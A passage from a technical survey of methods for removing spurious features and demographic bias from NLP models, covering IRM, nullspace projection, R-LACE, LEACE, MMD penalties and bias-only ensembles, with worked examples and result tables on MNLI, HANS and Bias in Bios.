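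Freezing the encoder probably helped too. For the book reviews, the linear classifier had 768 weights and 80,000 training examples, so it could not memorise the wrong labels. DomainBed fine-tuned whole networks on its photographic datasets. A network that fits every training example can make the IRMv1 penalty vanish while still using the spurious feature. Grunenwald and colleagues list the frozen encoder as a limitation and leave full fine-tuning to later work.

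They also kept the classes balanced in every environment, which prevents IRM from rejecting a core feature because the mix of labels has changed. They compared IRM only with ordinary training, so their experiments do not show whether it would do better than balancing the data or reweighting the examples. A designer who knew the gender of each biography's subject could have used either of those methods instead.

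### Seeking invariance in a language model's answers

In December 2026, Lopez-Paz, a co-author of the IRM paper and DomainBed, attributed IRM's limited improvement over ordinary training partly to the labels. A single label carries only a few bits of information, so many different rules can fit the same examples. Lopez-Paz also cited the difficulty of solving the exact IRM problem.

Lopez-Paz proposes looking for invariance in the longer answers of language models, treating the context of a question as the environment. The user first asks the model which perspectives or irrelevant factors could change the answer. For a list of symptoms, the perspectives might be those of a rheumatologist, a haematologist and an endocrinologist. The model then answers the question once from each perspective, and in a final prompt the user asks what is invariant across the answers. If the answers have nothing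 in common, the model should decline to answer. The developer can also fine-tune the model on the result.

Self-consistency, an existing technique, samples several answers to the same question and takes a majority vote. Lopez-Paz's procedure changes the context each time and compares the reasoning as well as the conclusions. When a classifier labels a bird "waterbird", the label does not show whether the classifier used the background. A written explanation might mention the water, but this helps only if the explanation reflects how the model reached its answer.

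The proposal is a sketch without experiments, and it still depends on the choice of environments. If the model never produces a perspective that exposes a bias, the bias will remain in every answer. Perspectives from one model are also not independent, so they cannot reveal an error present throughout its training data. Lopez-Paz suggests that finding such errors would require other models, retrieved documents or real-world experiments.

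## Removing information with a guarantee, 2020 to 2026

While some researchers studied invariance across environments, others returned to the goal of adversarial training, which is to remove the biased feature from the representation. Elazar and Goldberg had recovered demographic attributes from encoders even when the adversary scored at chance, so the next methods came with proofs of what they remove. These methods leave the encoder unchanged and apply a linear projection to its output, which deletes chosen directions from every vector. The proofs cover only linear classifiers, which predict from a weighted sum of a vector's coordinates.

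### Iterative nullspace projection

*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP). INLP trains a linear classifier to predict the attribute, then projects every vector onto the classifier's nullspace, the directions that don't affect its output. For a two-valued attribute, this removes one direction. Other directions may still predict the attribute, so INLP repeats both steps on the projected vectors until no linear classifier does better than guessing the most common value. The designer then retrains the network's last layer on the projected vectors.

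A linear classifier could at first perfectly separate male-associated words from female-associated ones in GloVe, a set of pretrained word vectors. After 35 rounds of INLP, its accuracy fell to 49.3%, but a small network with one hidden layer still reached 85.0%.

INLP can also delete too much. In the running example, let c be +1 when the content cue points to contradiction and −1 otherwise, and let n be +1 when "not" is present and −1 otherwise. The first classifier for "not" uses only n, so the first round deletes n and leaves c, as the designer wants. But c still predicts whether "not" is present with 65% accuracy, so the second round deletes c too, leaving neither feature.

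For classification tasks, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues trained each round's classifier on examples with a single task label, because an attribute hidden across a whole dataset may still be recoverable within one class, such as nurses. In the running example, this would also prevent the second deletion, because c carries no information about "not" once the label is fixed. On real data, removing race from a tweet sentiment classifier still lowered accuracy, from 76% to 75% when race and sentiment were unrelated and from 84% to 67% when each sentiment class was 80% one group.

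### R-LACE

The direction that best predicts an attribute is not always the best one to delete. R-LACE, from Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, searches for the projection that does the most damage to the best linear classifier:

min over θ, max over P, of Σ ℓ(z_i, θ · P x_i),

where x_i is a vector, z_i its attribute, θ the classifier's weights, ℓ the loss and P a projection that deletes k directions. The set of such projections is not convex, which makes the search difficult. R-LACE therefore also allows partial deletions that add up to k directions, and alternates gradient steps on θ and P.

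The table shows results on the Bias in Bios biographies, using vectors from a frozen BERT. The last column shows how much the classifier's rate of recognising people's professions differs between men and women, combined over all professions. Always guessing the more common gender is right 53.5% of the time.

| Method | Gender recovered | Profession accuracy | Gap between men and women |
|---|---|---|---|
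| No removal | 99.3% | 79.1% | 0.145 |
| INLP, 1 direction | 99.0% | 79.1% | 0.137 |
| INLP, 100 directions | 53.2% | 71.9% | 0.099 |
| R-LACE, 1 direction | 52.5% | 78.9% | 0.109 |

R-LACE needed to remove only one direction, compared with about 100 for INLP. Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues also fine-tuned BERT with gradient reversal. The adversaries' accuracy fell almost to chance during training, but new classifiers recovered gender more than 99% of the time. On BERT fine-tuned without an adversary, R-LACE removed the linear information about gender and cut gender recovery from 96.9% to 54.6%. This had little effect on the unequal treatment of men and women, as the gap between them fell only from 0.123 to 0.117.

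In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) used an even simpler projection, which removed only the difference between the two groups' mean vectors. It protected against linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP.

### LEACE and the exact condition

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved why means are enough. Three conditions are equivalent:

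- No linear classifier has a lower expected loss than the best constant prediction, for any convex loss.
- The mean vector is the same for every value of the attribute.
- Every coordinate of the vector has zero covariance with the attribute.

The proof that equal means are sufficient uses Jensen's inequality. With a convex loss, replacing each vector by its group's mean cannot raise a linear classifier's average loss. If all the groups have the same mean, this replacement makes the classifier's output constant, so its original loss was no lower than that of the best constant. Conversely, if the means differ, a small weight along the difference lowers the cross-entropy loss.

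A projection meets the condition if it deletes s, the vector of covariances between the coordinates and the attribute. Deletion has to be complete. As *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) points out, a new linear classifier can undo mere shrinking by enlarging its weights. Many projections delete s, and LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the one that changes the vectors least in mean squared distance. For a two-valued attribute and vectors with mean zero, it is

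r(x) = x − s · (sᵀΣ⁻¹x) / (sᵀΣ⁻¹s),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the vectors.

In the running example, x = (c, n) and the attribute is n. The two cues agree in 65% of the pairs and disagree in 35%, so their covariance is 0.3 and s = (0.3, 1). Σ has ones on the diagonal and 0.3 elsewhere, which gives Σ⁻¹s = (0, 1) and

r(c, n) = (c, n) − n · (0.3, 1) = (c − 0.3n, 0).

The mean squared change is 1.09, compared with 1.17 for the orthogonal projection that deletes the same direction.

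| "Not" present | Content cue points to | Pairs | Remaining coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Contradiction | 325 | 0.7 |
| Yes | Other | 175 | −1.3 |
| No | Contradiction | 175 | 1.3 |
| No | Other | 325 | −0.7 |

The mean is zero with and without "not", as the condition requires. The sign still matches the content cue, so a linear classifier for the label scores 75%. But the method makes both means zero by subtracting part of "not" from the content cue, which leaves the classifier more confident of a contradiction when "not" is absent.

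On Bias in Bios, LEACE lowered BERT's profession accuracy from 79.3% to 77.3% and the gap between men and women from 0.198 to 0.084. Retraining the profession classifier on the erased vectors raised accuracy to 78.1%, but also raised the gap to 0.158.

### Non-linear classifiers and later training

The four values in the table are all different, so a non-linear classifier can tell without error whether "not" is present. A non-linear classifier that predicted the label could return to 80% training accuracy and the original bias. The guarantee also applies to loss, not accuracy, and a threshold at −1 correctly identifies whether "not" is present in 67.5% of the pairs.

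Real representations have the same weakness. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) reports that classifiers recovered the unwanted attribute from tweet embeddings 84.5% of the time after LEACE, compared with 88.0% before. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) proposes an autoencoder that must reconstruct the original vector while keeping its code statistically independent of the attribute. This protects against every classifier if both the reconstruction and the independence are perfect, which a finite training set cannot ensure.

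Belrose and colleagues wondered whether a network that kept training after erasure would learn to encode the attribute non-linearly. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, found that it can. They applied LEACE at a middle layer of DINOv2, an image encoder, and trained the whole network on Waterbirds photographs in which the background always matched the type of bird. They measured how well probes ranked water backgrounds above land ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. At the erased layer, a new linear probe scored 0.59 and a non-linear one above 0.98. Two layers later, linear probes worked again. The two backgrounds had the same mean vector but different covariances, and later layers can convert that difference back into a linear signal.

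Fel and colleagues did better by leaving the background in the representation and penalising its effect on the output. One penalty measured how much the output changed when they replaced an image's background component with that of another image. At the same layer, this raised accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background from 51.6% with ordinary training to 93.8%. They needed 64 birds pictured on both backgrounds to find the background component.

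### When the core and spurious features are correlated

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) argue against using any trained classifier as a stand-in for the spurious feature in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*. They prove that such a classifier can use the core feature even when the spurious feature alone would give it perfect accuracy. This can happen because logistic regression on separable data moves towards the boundary with the largest margin (the distance to the nearest example), and adding the core feature can increase that margin.

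Suppose each example has a core coordinate m and a spurious coordinate s. The attribute to be removed is present at (1, 1) and (−1, 3) and absent at (−1, −1) and (1, −3). A classifier that uses only s separates the two groups with a margin of 1, but one that weights both coordinates equally has a margin of 1.41. INLP therefore deletes the diagonal direction, which replaces m with (m − s)/2. A task classifier that used only m now also depends on s, and because the new value is zero at (1, 1), it can no longer classify that point. Further rounds shrink the vectors until no information remains.

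A similar argument applies to adversarial training. Two encoders can leave the adversary equally accurate even though only one uses the spurious feature, and that one can have the larger margin on the main task. The proofs assume a frozen encoder whose core and spurious features occupy separate coordinates, so Kumar and colleagues also ran experiments without these assumptions.

One test of INLP used a RoBERTa classifier trained to recognise contradictions in MNLI. All its training examples had the same value of the negation label, so it had no reason to rely on negation. INLP should have left this classifier unchanged, but its accuracy eventually fell to chance whenever negation and contradiction were correlated in the data used for INLP. Stopping early was not safe either. On a synthetic task with 80% agreement between the label and the spurious feature, changing that feature moved the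 predicted probability by about 25% when accuracy began to drop, which was more than before removal.

Adversarial training reduced an MNLI classifier's reliance on negation but left much of it in place. It did not significantly reduce reliance on the unwanted feature in two Twitter tasks or the synthetic task. When Kumar and colleagues started from an MNLI classifier that ignored negation, adversarial training made it use negation. They suggest starting from such a classifier as a basic check, since a removal method should not add a bias to a model that lacks it.

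LEACE does not train a classifier to find its direction, so the margin argument does not apply to it. It still mixes the two features when they are correlated, as the 0.3 in the running example shows.

### Which independence to require

These failures partly come from demanding that the representation be independent of the spurious feature outright, when independence given the label might be the right target. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, use causal models to choose between the two. They want a predictor f to be *counterfactually invariant*, which means that its output for a text X would have been the same if the spurious feature Z had been different and everything else had stayed fixed. Ordinary data never contain both versions of a text, so they derive conditions that an invariant predictor must satisfy in the data that do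 exist:

- If the label Y causes the text, f(X) ⊥ Z | Y.
- If the text causes the label, and a hidden common cause links Z to the label, f(X) ⊥ Z.
- If the text causes the label, and the link comes from how people selected the examples, f(X) ⊥ Z | Y, provided that Z adds nothing to the prediction apart from this link.

The first case matches the running example, where the two cues are independent only once the label is known. In the second, the core part of the text is independent of Z overall, but fixing the label can make them correlated. NLI belongs to the first case because crowd workers wrote each hypothesis to fit a label. Predicting whether readers will find a review helpful belongs to the second if, for example, books attract both more positive reviews and more generous votes.

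The conditions are necessary but not sufficient. A predictor can satisfy them on average while its output still changes for individual texts.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

To enforce these conditions, Veitch and colleagues replace the adversary with a penalty based on maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two distributions. Let a and a′ be predictions for two random examples without the spurious feature, b and b′ predictions for two examples with it, and k a function that measures how similar two predictions are. Then

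MMD² = E[k(a, a′)] + E[k(b, b′)] − 2E[k(a, b)].

With a suitable k, this is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The marginal penalty compares all examples that have the feature with all those that don't. The conditional penalty makes this comparison separately for each label and adds the results. Training estimates the penalty on each batch and adds it to the loss, so there is no second network to balance against the first. The designer still needs a label for the spurious feature.

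In the running example, let k be 1 for identical predictions and 0 otherwise. A predictor that follows the content cue labels 65% of the pairs with "not" and 35% of the pairs without it as contradictions, which gives a marginal MMD² of 0.18. Its conditional penalty is zero because the content cue is independent of "not" within each label.

Veitch and colleagues tested both penalties on BERT. In one experiment, they altered "the" and "a" in clothing reviews so that the alteration correlated with the rating, then switched it to see how often the predicted rating changed. The rating causes the text here, so the conditional penalty should work better in theory. It reduced the share of changed predictions to 1.4%. The marginal penalty got no lower than 2.8%, and strong versions of it badly hurt accuracy.

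They also trained classifiers on ordinary reviews, with sentiment as the spurious feature, and swapped positive and negative adjectives. The penalty that matched the causal direction made predictions more stable under these swaps. When the task was to predict whether a product was clothing, where the label causes the text, the marginal penalty made predictions less stable than no penalty. Matching penalties also improved accuracy when the correlation changed, but reduced it on data like the training set.

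On MNLI, the conditional penalty considerably improved accuracy on the combination of label and negation (present or absent) where accuracy was lowest, with only a small loss in overall accuracy. The marginal penalty gave no improvement on that combination. When the conditional penalty was too strong, the classifier gave every pair the same label.

### Conditional erasure and language models

The choice between the two conditions also matters for linear erasure. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove that when the attribute and the task label are correlated, a representation cannot satisfy both unless it loses all linear information about the task. If the mean vector within each label does not depend on the attribute, the overall means for the two attribute values differ by

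β(m₁ − m₀),

where m₁ and m₀ are the mean vectors for the two labels and β is the difference in how often label 1 occurs with and without the attribute. This is zero only if β is zero or the labels have the same mean.

In the running example, LEACE leaves an average of 0.2 for contradictions with "not" and 0.8 for those without it. Equalising the means within each label would delete n and keep c. In a test on chest X-rays, the task was to detect a collapsed lung and the attribute to remove was the presence of a chest tube. After LEACE, classifiers could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis. A version of LEACE that works within each label recovered most of the task performance that LEACE had lost, with similar leakage.

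Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, instead keep the overall condition and also require the projection to preserve the covariance between the vectors and the task label. They prove that the added requirement makes no difference if the designer retrains the last layer without regularisation, because every projection that deletes the same direction then leads to the same predictions. It can matter for a language model whose last layer stays fixed.

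They tested this by measuring whether Llama 2 7B continued sentences about professions with "he" or "she". Each profession had one score for stereotyped gender (as in "plumber") and one for factual gender (as in "waitress"). Before erasure, a one-point rise in the stereotype score multiplied the odds of "he" by 3.59, and a one-point rise in the factual score multiplied them by 15.7. LEACE changed these factors to 0.85 and 12.1, and the new method changed them to 0.79 and 24.3. The new method made the factual association stronger than in the original model, so preserving a covariance does not guarantee that the model's behaviour stays the same.

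Adversarial training can also remove information from one vector in a language model but leave it in others. Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Vectors Are Not Neutral*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to summarise hospital records while a gradient-reversal adversary was trained to predict the patient's recorded race from the vector at the last token of the prompt. New linear and non-linear probes on that vector scored close to the 20% expected by chance, a better result than Elazar and Goldberg's, and the summaries remained about as good. But probes on the average of all the prompt's token vectors, which the adversary had not been trained on, predicted race correctly much more often.

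## Repairs to the bias-only ensemble, 2020 to 2026

Researchers kept improving the bias-only ensembles of 2019, which had four weaknesses. They usually lost accuracy on ordinary test data, needed a detailed description of the bias, relied on the bias-only model's probabilities being accurate, and mostly dealt with one bias at a time.

### Softer targets

A product of experts loses accuracy on MNLI. *Mind the Trade-off* (Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych, 2020) traced most of this loss to the examples that the bias-only model already gets right, which contribute little to training. Adding the bias-only model back at test time restored accuracy on MNLI, but accuracy on HANS, the word-overlap test, fell back to its original level.

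Their alternative, confidence regularisation, keeps every example but lowers the confidence that the main model should have in the biased ones. They first train a teacher, a network with the same architecture as the main model, in the ordinary way. Let p_j be the teacher's probability for label j, and let β be the bias-only model's probability for the correct label. The main model then trains on softened targets:

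target for label j = p_j^(1 − β) / Σ_k p_k^(1 − β).

The target equals the teacher's prediction when β is zero and is almost uniform when β is close to 1. The method has no settings to tune, which helps because HANS has no development set.

| Training of BERT | MNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.3% | 61.1% |
| On the teacher's predictions, not softened | 84.6% | 64.4% |
| On true labels, weighted by the softened probabilities | 84.7% | 65.3% |
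| Confidence regularisation | 84.3% | 69.1% |

The product of experts reached 69.2% on HANS but lost 1.6 points on the MNLI test set. Most of the HANS gain from confidence regularisation came from pairs in which the hypothesis is an unbroken run of the premise's words (accuracy rose from 52.7% to 66.5%) or a grammatical unit of the premise (57.9% to 67.2%). Accuracy rose by less than one point on the pairs that test plain word overlap.

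The formula helps explain why accuracy on MNLI holds up. Raising probabilities to a positive power never changes their order, so the teacher's most probable label is also the most probable in the softened target. In the running example, ordinary training gives contradiction a probability of 57% when "not" is present but the content points the other way, and the softened targets for those pairs average 53%. A main model that fitted these targets exactly would still predict contradiction, with less confidence. The gains on HANS must therefore come from an imperfect fit, or from how softer targets affect predictions on sentence pairs that are rare in training.

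Confidence regularisation did less well on Quora Question Pairs (QQP), where a model decides whether two questions mean the same thing. PAWS, a related test set, contains question pairs that share most of their words. The product of experts raised accuracy on PAWS non-duplicates from 9.8% to 49.9%, but lowered accuracy on duplicates from 96.9% to 71.0%. Confidence regularisation reached only 19.8% on non-duplicates but kept 91.0% on duplicates. Word-overlap features alone are enough to classify almost 80% of the QQP training examples correctly, and β exceeds 0.8 for 53% of them, compared with 12% in MNLI. Most of the softened targets were therefore close to uniform, and the main model learned little from them.

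### Training both models together

Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues, who trained both models at once, did not need a finished bias-only model. Their debiased focal loss is

−(1/N) Σ_i (1 − b_i)^γ · log p_i,

where b_i and p_i are the bias-only and main models' probabilities for the correct label of example i, and N is the number of examples. With γ at zero this is ordinary training, and with γ at 1 it is the reweighting baseline of 2019.

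| Joint training of BERT | MNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.5% | 61.9% |
| Product of experts | 84.2% | 66.3% |
| Debiased focal loss, γ = 2 | 84.0% | 69.3% |
| Debiased focal loss, γ = 3 | 82.8% | 72.0% |

Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues chose the last setting by comparing five values of γ on HANS, so its score is biased upward. Two-stage training had already reached 67.9% with the product and 69.2% with reweighting. Joint training saves a step but did not clearly improve accuracy on HANS.

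Debiased focal loss can reduce a weaker network's overall accuracy. It raised InferSent's accuracy on the hard SNLI pairs from 68.9% to 73.1%, but lowered its accuracy on the full SNLI test set from 84.2% to 73.5%. The product of experts lowered the latter only to 80.4%.

Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues also trained BERT on SNLI and tested it on 12 other datasets. Both methods improved accuracy on all ten datasets outside MNLI, whose biases closely resemble SNLI's. The gains ranged from 0.2 to 3.8 points after tuning on development data from each dataset.

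*Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021), which mainly probes debiased models, notes that confidence regularisation does not fit easily into joint training because it needs a teacher model that has already been trained.

### Weak models in place of a described bias

A designer may suspect that a dataset is biased without knowing how. Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, assumed that a network learns superficial patterns first. To check this, they added a code for one of the three labels to 30% of MNLI's hypotheses. The code matched the true label in 60% to 90% of those cases. Early in training, BERT scored 100% on test pairs whose code matched the true label and almost 0% on pairs whose code didn't.

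They therefore used a briefly trained copy of BERT as the bias-only model. For MNLI, they trained this shallow model on 2,000 random examples for three epochs, or passes through the data. The existing methods then used its predictions on the remaining examples in place of the original bias-only model's. They chose the number of examples and epochs so that the shallow model was right on 60% to 70% of unseen training examples and made over 90% of its predictions with a confidence above 0.9.

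Other researchers weakened the bias model in different ways. Sanh and colleagues (2021) used a version of BERT with about 4 million parameters, while the main model had 110 million. Ghaddar, Langlais and colleagues (2021), in *End-to-End Self-Debiasing Framework for Robust NLU Training*, built the bias model from the main model's shallow layers and trained the two together. *BLIND* (2022) applies debiased focal loss to social biases without demographic labels. It uses a second model to predict whether the main model will classify an example correctly, and gives less weight to examples where success is easy to predict.

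The table combines results from Utama and colleagues with a later comparison from *Improving Bias Mitigation through Bias Experts in Natural Language Understanding* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2023).

| Source of the bias-only predictions | Method | MNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary training | 84.5% | 61.5% |
| Word-overlap features | Product | 82.9% | 67.9% |
| Word-overlap features | Confidence regularisation | 84.3% | 69.1% |
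| BERT trained on 2,000 examples | Product | 80.7% | 68.5% |
| BERT trained on 2,000 examples | Reweighting | 81.4% | 68.6% |
| BERT trained on 2,000 examples | Confidence regularisation | 83.9% | 67.7% |
| Small BERT (Sanh and colleagues) | Product | 83.3% | 67.9% |
| Shallow layers (Ghaddar and colleagues) | Joint training | 83.2% | 71.2% |

The weak models did about as well on HANS as the handcrafted features, and they may generalise slightly better. Utama and colleagues tested confidence regularisation on four other NLI datasets. With word-overlap features, accuracy rose on two and fell on two, while with the shallow model it rose on all four, by 1.1 points on average.

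The product of experts lost more accuracy on MNLI with the shallow model, which covers several biases and so reduces the influence of more examples. To limit this loss, Utama and colleagues raised the shallow model's probabilities to a power that fell from 1 to 0.8 during training, then renormalised them. This annealing raised the product of experts' accuracy on MNLI to 81.9% but lowered its accuracy on HANS to 66.8%. With reweighting, annealing improved both scores, to 82.3% on MNLI and 69.7% on HANS. On QQP, letting the power fall to zero made the model rely on word overlap as much as it originally had, so BERT can pick up a bias even late in training.

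These methods still assume that the bias is easier to learn than the task, and the designer must decide how weak the bias-only model should be. Utama and colleagues made that choice using only training data, but their criteria came from the experiment with an artificial bias. Those criteria might select a poor model for a dataset with a subtler bias or an easier task.

### When the weak model learns the task

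The two cues in the running example are simple, so a weak model could learn both. Its probabilities would then match the training data exactly, and a product of experts would leave the main model with nothing to learn.

Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2020) report a similar result in *Learning to Model and Ignore Dataset Bias with Mixed Capacity Ensembles*. They trained smaller models on the full input, froze them and used them in the 2019 ensembles. The main models always did poorly, sometimes almost at chance, probably because the small models had learned much more than the bias.

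Utama and colleagues' shallow models also seem to have learned part of the task. Of the ten models trained on MNLI, nine scored 61% to 65% overall, and the tenth failed to learn and guessed at random. The nine scored 72% to 77% on pairs that a hypothesis-only classifier gets right and 48% to 50% on pairs that it gets wrong. This gap shows that they had captured much of the hypothesis bias. But a model that used only this bias would score below 33% on the second group, so the nine must also have used other biases, core features or both.

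Clark and colleagues' solution was to train the weak and main models together. The loss is the error of their combined prediction plus 0.2 times the weak model's own error. The second term encourages the weak model, rather than the main model, to learn any pattern that the weak model can represent.

They also tried to stop the main model from learning the same patterns as the bias-only model. At each step, they refitted both models' final classifiers so that each predicted the label as well as possible from its own representation, and then multiplied the two predictions. Suppose the word "not" gives odds of 4 to 1 for a label. If both representations contained the word, each classifier would predict those odds and the product would be 16 to 1. The training loss would penalise this excess confidence until one representation dropped the word. Multiplying the predictions is correct only if the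 representations are independent given the label, so training favours representations that are.

| Test | Ordinary training | Weak model trained jointly | Known bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-CP | 57.7% | 68.4% | 70.3% |
| Hard MNLI pairs | 75.6% | 77.6% | 79.8% |
| HANS | 61.0% | 64.4% | 67.9% |
| Animal photographs with misleading backgrounds | 78.4% | 80.0% | 87.7% |

The joint method recovered most of the possible gain on VQA-CP but little of it on the photographs. Knowing the bias improved results on the photographs but also cut accuracy on the full set from 90.7% to 78.4%. The independence step added nine points on VQA-CP, made almost no difference on HANS and reduced accuracy on the photographs.

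On VQA-CP, they also used the weak model to rule out absurd answers. For example, the words "how many" legitimately imply that the answer is a number, but the weak model learns this first and so may keep the main model from learning it. At test time, they removed any answer to which the weak model gave a very low probability, and the main model chose from the rest. This step accounts for 2.3 points of the VQA-CP result.

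Results still depended on the choice of weak model. When Clark and colleagues used the same architecture for both models, the result was often worse than ordinary training. They also got no improvement on MNLI with a weak model built on BERT's third or sixth layer, although Ghaddar and colleagues later succeeded with shallow layers. Clark and colleagues set the 0.2 weight using out-of-distribution examples, but used the same value for every task.

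### Calibrating the bias-only model

A bias-only model can rely on the right feature and still give wrong probabilities, which then distort the main model. For two balanced labels, Xiong and colleagues prove that once the bias-only model's calibration error passes a threshold, any further increase makes the main model agree less often with the intended predictor. The threshold is lower when the core features leave more doubt about the label.

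In the running example, the correct bias-only probability of contradiction is 80% when "not" is present. The main model still chooses the label that the content cue indicates if the bias-only probability is between 57% and 92%. Above 92%, it labels every pair with "not" as "other", and below 57% it labels every such pair a contradiction. If the content cue were right only 60% of the time, the 57–92% range would shrink to 73–86%.

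A second theorem, on in-distribution accuracy, states that the main model fails to choose the label most likely to be correct exactly when the bias-only model gives that label a higher probability than the full input justifies. For pairs that contain "not" but whose content points away from contradiction, the probability of contradiction is 57% given the full input, but the bias-only model puts it at 80%, so the main model chooses "other". An overconfident bias-only model makes this happen more often than necessary.

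Xiong and colleagues therefore calibrate the bias-only model before training the main one. Temperature scaling divides the bias-only model's scores by one fitted number, which changes the model's confidence but not the labels it chooses. Dirichlet calibration fits a linear transformation of the model's log-probabilities, and it worked better in most tests. The table shows results for the product of experts before and after Dirichlet calibration. Calibration error is the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, in percentage points.

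| Bias-only model | Calibration error | Out-of-distribution accuracy | In-distribution accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-overlap features, MNLI | 9.8 → 4.5 | HANS, 68.1% → 70.7% | 82.8% → 84.1% |
| Shallow BERT, MNLI | 7.4 → 1.5 | HANS, 69.0% → 70.7% | 80.7% → 82.3% |
| Hypothesis only, MNLI | 3.0 → 0.9 | Hard pairs, 79.4% → 79.4% | 83.2% → 82.7% |
| Claim only, FEVER | 7.1 → 1.7 | Balanced set, 62.0% → 65.9% | 84.0% → 87.1% |

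Calibration improved results on FEVER, the fact-checking dataset, by much more than the variation between runs. The HANS gains are less certain, because the uncalibrated product with word-overlap features had a standard deviation of 3.4 points over five runs. Calibrating the hypothesis-only model lowered in-distribution accuracy because the model was already underconfident. Calibration also reduced the learned-mixin's HANS accuracy from 65.5% to 62.7%, but the theorems do not cover that method. Gains on image classification were inconsistent.

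These results count against one of Utama and colleagues' criteria. A shallow model that is over 90% confident in most of its predictions but right only 60% to 70% of the time is badly overconfident. Their annealing partly corrects this, because raising probabilities to the power 0.8 is temperature scaling with a temperature of 1.25.

### Several biases at once

Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues found that correcting one bias in MNLI did not correct another. Training the main model in a product with a hypothesis-only model raised accuracy on the hard MNLI pairs from 77.6% to 79.2% but lowered HANS accuracy from 61.9% to 60.4%. Adding a word-overlap model to the product gave 78.6% on the hard pairs and 68.0% on HANS, so the two corrections were compatible in this case.

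Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Model-agnostic Debiasing Strategies for Robust Natural Language Inference*, had less success with three biases. They trained BERT on MNLI with separate bias-only models for word overlap, the hypothesis and sentence length. The table first shows reweighting for each bias, then three ways of combining the corrections. The third column covers pairs containing words typical of a different label, and the fourth covers sentences lengthened with irrelevant text.

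| Bias corrected | HANS | Misleading words | Length test | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.8% | 73.9% | 82.2% | 83.5% |
| Word overlap | 69.2% | 70.6% | 82.3% | 84.2% |
| Hypothesis | 65.7% | 74.7% | 81.6% | 84.3% |
| Sentence length | 56.9% | 75.2% | 82.6% | 80.3% |
| All three, weights multiplied | 54.6% | 71.7% | 82.6% | 84.0% |
| All three, product of experts | 61.5% | 70.4% | 79.9% | 81.2% |
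| Three reweighted models combined at test time | 72.5% | 73.9% | 83.1% | 84.5% |

Correcting for sentence length lowered HANS accuracy by 6.9 points and raised the score on the length test by only 0.4. The product version of this correction also lowered HANS accuracy, by 4.3 points, which makes chance a less likely explanation. However, each figure is the median of only three runs. Correcting for word overlap reduced accuracy on misleading words by 3.3 points, but that test has only about 370 pairs.

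Multiplying all three weights gave the worst HANS score. Sentence length and word overlap are probably related, so multiplying the weights may have corrected for the same information twice. Training three separate models and combining their predictions avoids this problem. It gave the best HANS score but requires running three networks at test time. Combining networks often raises accuracy anyway, and the comparison does not include a combination of three ordinary BERT models. Liu and colleagues also found that changing the pretrained model could help as much as these corrections. With ordinary training, RoBERTa-base scored 72.0% on HANS and RoBERTa-large scored 80.0%.

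Jeon and colleagues used a separate bias-only model for each label instead of each bias. Each of these "bias experts" is a small binary classifier that separates one label from the rest. In MNLI this also partly separates the biases, since word overlap is associated with entailment and negation with contradiction. Jeon and colleagues observed that an ordinary three-way classifier learns biases more slowly than binary classifiers do and learns core features sooner, whereas a bias-only model should do the opposite.

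The method first trains a small three-way model, then one expert for each label. Each expert's training gives more weight to examples of its own label that are easy for the small model, and to examples of other labels that are hard for it. This encourages the expert to learn the bias typical of its own label. The experts' probabilities are then combined and used with the main model in a product of experts.

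This raised BERT's HANS accuracy to 72.6%, compared with 67.9% without either the binary classifiers or the extra weighting. MNLI accuracy was 82.7%, 1.8 points below ordinary training. On HANS pairs without entailment, accuracy rose from 52.4% to 83.7% for plain word overlap, but reached only 26.4% when the hypothesis was an unbroken run of the premise's words.

*Partition-and-Debias* (2023) uses a separate expert for each bias and does not need the biases to be specified in advance. It penalises similar predictions to push the experts towards using different features.

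### The product-of-experts study of April 2026

Mathew tested confidence-based weighting on ELECTRA-small, a pretrained network with 14 million parameters. The paper calls this weighting a product of experts. Accuracy on SNLI hardly changed, and agreement with the hypothesis-only model fell by about five points, to 45.0%.

The meaning of the second result depends on the hypothesis-only model's accuracy, because an error-free classifier would agree with that model exactly as often as the model is right. The paper gives two figures for this accuracy, 57.7% and 45.8%. The first cannot belong to the model in the comparison, because that model and the debiased one would then both be right on at least 46.8% of the pairs, and they agree on only 45.0%. With the second figure, the fall in agreement brings the main model close to an error-free classifier's rate of agreement. However, a hypothesis-only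 model with that accuracy captures much less of SNLI's bias than the earlier ones, which scored over 60%.

On 150 test pairs with negation and high word overlap, accuracy rose from 78.9% to 82.7%, a difference of about six pairs. The paper's evidence for its weighting strength is also thin, because it compares different strengths only in a simulation. The example weights it lists differ by a factor of ten between the least and most biased examples, but its formula gives a factor of less than four.

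Mathew's study does not improve on the older results, and it did not include tests on HANS or the hard SNLI pairs. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues' product of experts had already improved BERT's performance on the hard pairs, though its score on the full SNLI test set fell by 0.4 points.

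## Checks on the reported gains, 2020 to 2026

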